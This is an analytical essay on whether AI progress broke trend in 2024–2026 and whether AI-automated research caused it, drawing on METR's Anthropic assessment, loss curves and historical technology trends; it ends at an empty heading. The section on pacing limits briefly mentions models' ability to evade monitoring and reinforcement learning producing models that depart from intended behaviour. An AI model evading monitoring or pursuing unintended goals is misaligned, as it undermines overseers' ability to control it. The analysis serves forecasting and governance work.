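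To test whether the research loop alone could sustain an acceleration, they multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1. The first is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, which is λ/β in the production function. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. The second is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the ECI. The third is the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises 2.72-fold (one natural-log unit), which they estimate at 6.5. With these estimates, the acceleration sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

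Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on Anthropic staff reports of a fourfold productivity gain, spread over 16 ECI points. They consider the fourfold figure too high, and a gain on engineering tasks differs from a gain in total research effort. But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 points, the figure would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. They think the effect is probably increasing, so it is unclear from this calculation whether the threshold is near.

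Two of the researchers added in a note for METR that the evidence for each of these obstacles is not overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The effect may also differ between series. AI is most useful for research whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. That could speed up progress in programming and mathematics while work that is harder to check continues at its old pace. A forecaster who found a break in coding benchmarks could not assume the same break would appear in economic output.

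### How laboratories respond to limits

Expectations and incentives, which are central to Lucas's argument, matter again when someone tries to slow AI down. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. In December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

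Loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could stop a less capable model before a more capable one. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored 137 on capabilities, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

Laboratories could also worsen a model's perplexity score without making the model less capable, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a new training objective or an unusual way of splitting text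 into tokens counted as cheating.

Kaplan's remaining objection is a true Lucas critique. A limit that applied only to pretraining would give laboratories a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, but any past relationship between loss and capability reflects how they divided their effort without that limit.

A toy laboratory shows how far this can throw off a forecast. It has 13 units of effort a year to divide between pretraining (P) and reinforcement learning (R), and its capability score rises by

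3·√P + 2·√R

The best division is 9 units for pretraining and 4 for reinforcement learning, which gives 9 points a year from pretraining and 4 from reinforcement learning, or 13 in total. A regulator then bans further pretraining progress. An analyst who assumes that reinforcement learning will continue as before predicts a gain of 4 points a year. But the laboratory moves all 13 units to reinforcement learning and gains 7.2. The ban cuts progress by 45%, while the analyst had predicted 69%.

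The shift may have its own drawbacks. Kaplan believes that reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

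The same limit could also produce different trends depending on how long laboratories expect it to last, just as firms' decisions about when to use Lucas's investment tax credit depended on how long they expected the credit to last. A laboratory that expects to resume pretraining in six months has good reason to keep looking for better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues warn that discoveries left unused during the limit could produce very fast catch-up growth if the limit ended or one company broke it. A laboratory that expected the limit to be permanent would have less reason to stockpile them.

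A binding limit would complicate any test for a break. While it held, the steep line that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's recent loss would go flat, whatever was happening to capabilities, and it might drop suddenly once the limit ended. We could infer little from either change about how productive the researchers were.

Laboratories may respond to a shortage of compute in a similar way. Past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because laboratories planned to build ever larger models and looked for improvements that suited them. If laboratories expected compute to stay fixed, they would look for improvements that help smaller runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Estimates from the years of rapid scaling could then exaggerate how soon AI researchers with a fixed amount of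 compute would run out of useful discoveries.

People who design limits can try to anticipate these responses. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They require a definition under which the limit would still slow progress if companies relabeled or rearranged their activities to escape it, and they would rather include some harmless work than leave a gap. Kaplan would track several measures alongside loss, including the capabilities of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit even on its own, because it would provide some extra time and others could improve it later, but they would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well.

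## Have technology and AI trends broken before, and what broke them?

Technology trends break fairly often, but in most technologies the breaks have been too small or too rare to make extrapolation useless. AI trends have broken several times since 2010, with both speedups and slowdowns.

### Extrapolation across many technologies

The best evidence for trusting trends comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had become significantly cheaper, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each technology, they picked a past year and used only the six most recent costs up to that year to forecast later ones. Repeating this for every possible year gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

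Their method treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average from the latest cost. If the true average never changes and the yearly shocks are independent, the mean squared error after τ years, measured in units of the yearly noise variance, should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope. The fraction in front allows for error in the estimated noise. With m = 5, the typical error is 1.5 times the yearly noise after one year and 7.7 times after ten. With m = 16, the ten-year error falls to 4.3 times the yearly noise.

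Farmer and Lafond found that squared forecast errors grew with the horizon at the rate the formula predicts, and that forecasts kept improving as the window of past data lengthened to 16 years. If slopes changed often, errors would grow faster and older data would make forecasts worse. The squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, but allowing each year's shock to carry over partly into the next accounted for the difference. Several of the series contain clear structural breaks, which made some forecasts worse, but the method still worked overall.

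A reliable forecast can still be very wide. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and in 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt. The method gave a 5% chance that they would cost at least that much in 2030. With the same inputs, its middle forecast is about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% range of $0.02 to just over $1.

The sample also makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it was. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. About three quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals and metals, and only five of the 53 became cheaper by more than 15% a year. Faster-improving technologies had noisier trends, and many AI measures improve several-fold a year.

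A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested whether forecasts improve when they are based on total production to date instead of time. Wright's law, as this approach is known, assumes that people learn by producing. It did only slightly better than the time trend, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. If production grows at a steady rate, both methods give nearly the same forecast, so past data can't show much advantage for either. Their forecasts would diverge sharply only if production changed pace.

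### Steady growth while the work changed

Moore's law is a closer parallel to automated research. In the early 1970s, engineers drew much of a chip's layout by hand. Software later took over most of the work of placing and connecting components, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, with no visible acceleration.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Design software may have helped research effort keep up with the rising difficulty. Without it, Moore's law might have slowed decades ago. The example shows that partial automation can leave a trend straight, but it isn't evidence of what happens when automation is nearly complete, because people still did the rest of the work.

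US income per head has grown by about 2% a year since the late 19th century, even as electrification, cars and computers spread. On a chart of the whole period, even the productivity slowdown of 1973 is a modest bend. This steady growth is probably the strongest reason to doubt that any single technology will change a whole economy's growth rate.

Economic growth has been steady for only a short part of human history. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* points out that growth has been roughly constant since 1900 but sped up a lot over the longer run.

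Even when past growth was smooth, forecasters still have to decide how to extend it. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that growth by a constant amount each year fits total factor productivity better than growth by a constant percentage. Suppose productivity starts at 100. After 35 years, it reaches 200 if it grows by 2% a year, but only 170 if it gains 2 points a year. After 70 years, the figures are 400 and 240.

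*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) finds that the numbers of AI papers and patents have grown steadily over the long run, doubling about every ten years. The "AI winters", periods from the 1970s to the 1990s when funding and confidence fell, barely show in these trends. But patents have grown much faster since 2012, doubling about as fast as the paper's index of machine-learning benchmarks, which doubles every 2.5 to 3 years.

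### Jumps and changes of pace

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for trends that extrapolation would have got badly wrong. It measures a jump by how many years earlier progress arrived than the old rate would have predicted. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

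Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology generally. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 helped start the deep-learning boom, did not produce a jump that large in image recognition.

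These jumps are level shifts, but changes in slope matter more to a long-range forecast. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change came with a jump.

| Trend | Development | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled vehicles | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
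| Airspeed record | The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | A new family of ceramics, 1986–87 | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |

Grace describes the link between jumps and changes of pace as a quick observation that someone should check. If the link holds up, a forecaster who sees a sudden jump should also consider faster progress afterwards more likely.

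Some jumps happened because a technology that was improving faster overtook an older one. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Aircraft speeds had been rising much faster than ship speeds, but aircraft couldn't fly far enough to make the crossing. The first nonstop flight across averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles made another such jump possible in 1957. Grace argues that people tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this second jump, although the record for crossing the Atlantic showed no sign of it.

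Automated research could follow the same pattern and have little effect on overall progress until AI systems contribute more than people do. But the analogy is limited, because none of these technologies took over the research that improved them.

### Changes of growth mode

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, which is about 250 times as fast. The model gives industry an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, about 140 times as fast as farming, although the transition to industry is still incomplete and actual growth is slower. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every week or two.

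Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from. Hanson also fitted a model that splits the industrial revolution into two steps. It matches the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but its estimates of the next doubling time range from 18 days to four years.

Hanson tested both models on data ending in 1900. The two-step model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry 40 years later than the full data do. Most of the early output figures are converted from rough population estimates. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within the next century.

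The growth modes show that a growth rate can hold for thousands of years and then change by a factor of a hundred or more. They are poor evidence about when that might happen again or whether AI research would cause it. The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured are a better guide to ordinary breaks over the next few years, but they come entirely from technologies that people were improving.

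### Training compute since 2010

At least one AI trend, the growth in training compute, has broken sharply enough to make extrapolation useless. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. Extending the old trend from 2010 to 2022 would have predicted roughly a 150-fold increase, while doubling every six months gives nearly a 17 million-fold increase.

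Better chips can explain only part of this growth. With a 20-month doubling time, compute grows 1.5-fold a year, and with a six-month doubling time it grows fourfold. If hardware kept improving at the old rate, the remaining 2.6-fold a year had to come from using more chips or running them for longer, and both cost money. Deep learning gave companies a reason to spend it, since larger networks trained on more data worked better. Douglas and Verstyuk show the size of the shift by comparing the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with US investment in computer equipment. The ratio rose from 3% in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

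A second change came in late 2015, when firms began to train a separate group of very large models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute for this group doubled about every ten months, according to Sevilla and colleagues, as quoted by Douglas and Verstyuk. This was an upward level shift followed by slower growth than the six-month doubling trend.

Extending the slower trend would have underestimated later growth. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 over three years, compared with 12 at the ten-month doubling time. The two estimates cover different sets of models, but a forecaster extending a trend in 2020 would have had to decide which set mattered.

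### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, is the most complete test of the 2024 acceleration in the ECI and time horizons. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index described earlier, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

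The study fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | One constant pace |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump and a new pace |
| Bent line | a straight line with at most one bend | A new pace from a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
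| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Pace eventually grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite progress by a finite date |

Epoch AI compared the curves out of sample. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and tested its predictions for models released in the next six months. It then added one more observation, refitted all eight curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. It ranked the curve with the smallest average error best. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon before running the comparison and also checked horizons from the next release up to a year.

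Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI changed which models counted, for example by using the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setting models. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping observations changed the ranking. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so there is strong evidence of an acceleration but not of its exact shape.

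On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have recently trained them. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the other three measures suggest, since all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

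The study can't isolate which feature of reasoning models mattered, because within a few months companies scaled up reinforcement learning, let models use more compute while answering, and trained them to write out intermediate steps. A forecaster in early 2024 also couldn't have used the winning curve to predict the break, because there were no reasoning models to fit a line to.

If the acceleration came mainly from reinforcement learning, part of it could be temporary. Suppose a laboratory's total training compute grows fourfold a year, while the share it spends on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% in one year and to 50% in the next. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second, but only fourfold a year once the share stops rising. Capabilities would keep the gains from the fast period but then improve more slowly. Capability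 measures had not slowed in this way by late 2026, but other changes may have been sustaining the pace by then.

### Was it an S-curve?

An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizons fit this shape at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 frontier models in METR's data and put its midpoint, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025.

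An S-curve is very hard to rule out early on, because its first part gives a forecaster almost no information about the ceiling. A standard S-curve is only 5% below the exponential it started on when it reaches 5% of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against the observed horizons, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favors the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Predicting 1 minute for a model that manages 4 is a fourfold miss, but in minutes it is a smaller error than predicting 150 for a model that manages 160, which is off by only about 6%. The fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the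 data used to fit it.

New models soon contradicted the simple S-curve. In the preprint's data, the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of less than two hours. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so this one could never rise above four hours. On the day the preprint appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours. METR used its enlarged task suite, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about six hours, just inside the wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3 hours.

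The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that Anthropic's model and one that OpenAI released the same day effectively debunked Ge and colleagues' paper. That is fair for the paper's simple S-curve but too strong for its second model, in which the time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The second model put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026, so a few releases in February could not refute it. METR's measurements from November 2026 show continued gains, which count against a plateau soon after July, though the longest horizons are hard to measure.

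The second model also raises a more general problem for trend forecasts. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by eight over two years and then stops helping. If a new method arrives every two years, the horizon doubles every eight months on average, and the long-run trend looks exponential. If no new method arrives, growth stops. Anyone who extends the trend is therefore assuming that people, or AI systems, will keep finding new methods. Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that this assumption has usually held, at least among technologies that were already improving.

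### The slowdown in AI chips

Some AI trends have slowed. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted about 36-fold growth, but at the later rate the capacity sold grew about sixfold.

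Unusual demand drove the 2023 rate. Companies had just seen from ChatGPT and GPT-4 what large models could do, and Nvidia had a much better chip, the H100, to sell them. The slowdown that followed looks more like the end of a temporary surge than a new weakness in chip production. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any further slowdown could also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the data Epoch AI used.

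The growth rate here also depends on the choice of series. An estimate of total available capacity, which includes chips sold in earlier years, showed growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the 2023 surge and would hide much of the slowdown. The record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is also about 3.3-fold a year, because companies have been concentrating more chips in one place. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which raw computing capacity doesn't measure.

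### New methods and new money

People, not automated researchers, caused these changes in pace. Deep learning made large training runs worthwhile after 2010, and companies paid for them. ChatGPT's success set off the rush for chips in 2023, and chip sales grew more slowly after the rush ended. Reasoning models, and the extra compute companies used to train and run them, are the most likely cause of the acceleration in 2024.

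AI systems were doing too little research in 2024 to explain a doubling of pace. In the earlier example of a gradual takeover, growth doubled only once AI supplied about 95% of research labour. Different assumptions would lower that figure, but AI's share in 2024 was far below it. AI tools still helped people write code, and models generated some of the data that companies used to train other models.

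Given this history, a steeper trend is weaker evidence of automated research than it may seem. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an ordinary new method or spending boom will double the pace of progress next year, and a 10% chance that automation will. If the pace doubles and only one of the two can be responsible, the probability that it was automation is one third. To raise that probability further, the forecaster would need evidence about whether people or AI systems did the research. Even that evidence might not separate the two causes, because AI systems could find the next new method themselves.

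## Did AI progress speed up in 2025 and 2026, and did AI cause it?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before. METR made this estimate in November 2026 after 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff, and it tentatively attributes most of the speed-up to AI. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since early 2026. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the evidence about its cause is weaker and mostly secret.

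### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they did not ask to try those models.

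Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways and puts the later slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

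The true uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. That assumption matters because the index infers ability from the tasks a model passes. Suppose a new model passes 90% of a benchmark and the old one passed 50%. If the tasks vary widely in difficulty, the new model must be far more capable, but if they are all about equally hard, a small improvement in ability would be enough to produce the same gain.

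METR's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions of this kind, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, a year of recent progress would equal only about 13 months of earlier progress, so there would hardly be a break.

The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

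METR's overall estimate of "around twice" draws on the redacted evidence as well as the AECI. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified, gradable tasks. Not everyone on the team agreed with it.

Anthropic's redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The full report therefore might not settle the matter.

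Other details also affect how far readers can rely on the assessment. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models.

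### How much METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. At that share, Anthropic without AI's help would be improving at 1.2 times the old pace if the pace has doubled, or 1.06 times if it has risen only 1.3-fold.

In the research production function from earlier, with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, AI would have to multiply effective research labour about 2.8-fold to raise the pace from 1.2 to 2 with compute unchanged. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one. Kwa (2026) inferred from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output by the second quarter of 2026, although others at METR disagree.

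METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the most obvious alternative explanations, did not cause the acceleration. Its interviews with researchers are harder to interpret. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI assistance now lets them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring. One researcher said their "favored interpretation" was a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

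In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A person who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and the experiments may not produce useful results.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the speed-up in late 2025, and that AI's help had become the main cause by October 2026. An online thread posted by andsoitis in April 2026 quotes an explanation, apparently from Anthropic, that attributes the speed-up at that time to "specific human research advances". The source is second-hand, but it is consistent with METR's view of the early period.

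METR's main fit has a single steep line from October 2025 onwards. If human advances produced the steeper slope at first and AI produces most of it now, the human contribution must have shrunk about as fast as AI's grew. This could easily happen, because the gains from a new method often run out. But the original human advances could also still be driving most of the progress, in which case the chart would look the same and METR's 80% would be much too high.

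AI had not taken over the research either. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In the earlier example of a gradual takeover, growth doubled only once AI supplied about 95% of research labour. Either assistants that make each researcher more productive speed up progress more than that example allows, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

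*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

### The loss curves

OpenAI's loss record is evidence that does not depend on benchmark tasks. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected lines to it and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left one unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

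Techkoll reports that METR's ratio of the new slope to the old one ranges from about 4 to 10, depending on how METR fits the trend. The ratio varies this much because the old slope is close to zero. If the new slope is 0.156, the ratio is 4 with an old slope of 0.039 and about 10 with an old slope of 0.016. The amount of progress is easier to estimate. On METR's main fit, loss fell as much in five months after the break as in the three years before it.

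The earlier years were flat because OpenAI's base models hardly improved. Mowshowitz observes in a commentary on the data that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. METR's researchers then updated their post to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. They think this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so the slopes aren't directly comparable.

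Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic use strong AI models for their research, so if AI assistance had caused most of OpenAI's change, Anthropic's curve should probably have bent sharply too. It bent less, which suggests that something particular to OpenAI explains much of the sevenfold figure.

### Why the capability indexes did not bend as well

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a score METR uses in the update by Kinniment and colleagues, has a break in February 2026, although a break in loss at that time should, on the face of it, show up in what models can do. The AECI break in October 2025 is a separate event, four months earlier and at a different company.

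On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, such as by working in steps and correcting their own mistakes. Progress on the second ability can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. Models can use long outputs on both indexes, so the scores reflect both kinds of progress, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time.

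GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, show how large the second effect can be. Their losses were about the same, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

Suppose an index rises 15 points a year. At first, 1 point comes from better pretraining and 14 come from better use of long outputs. Pretraining then speeds up sevenfold, while gains from long outputs slow down:

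| Source of gain | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 7 |
| Use of long outputs | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

The index stays on its old trend line even though pretraining has changed dramatically. This requires gains from long outputs to slow by nearly half just as pretraining speeds up. The timing would be a remarkable coincidence if the two changes were unrelated, but a laboratory that moves people and computers from work on long outputs to pretraining will cause both. METR's researchers offered their explanation only as a possibility, in a type of note that METR reviews less carefully than its reports.

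If they are right, the break in loss may be real even though the ECI has no matching break. OpenAI's loss curve would then overstate how much faster its finished models are improving.

### Did Anthropic just catch up on reasoning?

nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's break was a late arrival of the change that OpenAI went through in 2024, when companies scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Each laboratory's own ECI record shows one sudden doubling of pace, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Progress was roughly linear before and after each break. The later one is visible in public models on the ordinary ECI, without any of Anthropic's internal data.

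If AI assistance had added a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, a lab that had already been through the first should have sped up again, to about four times its original pace. In nostalgebraist's reading of the sparse public data, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done this. Nobody credited AI agents with the doubling of OpenAI's pace in 2024, because the agents of the time were too weak, so AI assistance isn't needed to explain a similar doubling at Anthropic a year later.

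This would also explain why METR's ratio is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers. OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, so including its models makes the earlier industry trend steeper and the later change look smaller.

The argument is strong for the start of the break, when METR itself thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot, but less convincing for late 2026. METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each kind of training, so it could check for a late scale-up better than any outsider, and it still thought AI was the main cause by October. Readers can't see how METR weighed that evidence.

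### One unusually large model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, inferred from the price that the model was about five times larger. On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. A company that makes one unusually large model gets some future progress early, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate.

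A single jump like this can make a slope look much steeper. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, apart from one extra jump of 5 points (four months of progress) in the middle of a year. If an analyst fits a separate line to evenly spaced scores from that year, the jump adds 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 points to the slope. The pace then appears to have risen by half, to 22.5 points a year, although the underlying rate is still 15.

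Mowshowitz considers it valid to read the public models as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, although he never found that likely. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to METR's 1.9.

It is still possible that there was both a jump and a steeper slope. In one version of dprkay's chart, progress jumps with Mythos and the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. In another, the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, and the ratio is 1.69. A jump would then explain about a quarter to a third of the apparent increase in pace. These are informal fits to a handful of points, and dprkay warns that the whole pattern may be noise.

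METR's finding about compute is puzzling if Mythos was really so large. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the long-run compute trend, while the Opus models released around the same time used less compute than the trend implies. A chart of each model's training compute would settle this, but Anthropic has not published one.

### A backlog at OpenAI

gw's explanation for OpenAI's loss is that two years of delayed pretraining work arrived at once. gw cites some support for this from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said that a model known internally as Spud brought two years of research to fruition. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit.

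The timing of later models also fits. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used computers it already had to scale up in a few steps, which may have overlapped. People could have done all of this without much help from AI. gw calls this the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

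If a backlog explains the whole change, the average over both periods is a better guide to the future than the recent slope. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year for three years and then by 0.156 a year for nine months, a total of about 0.18, or 0.05 a year on average. Over the next few models, the loss should then fall at a rate closer to 0.05 a year than 0.156. A laboratory that never stopped improving its pretraining should also have a smoother curve, and Anthropic's is smoother.

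The backlog does not rule out that AI contributed. Two years of ideas still had to become working code within a few months, and coding agents may have greatly sped up that work.

### Measurement error

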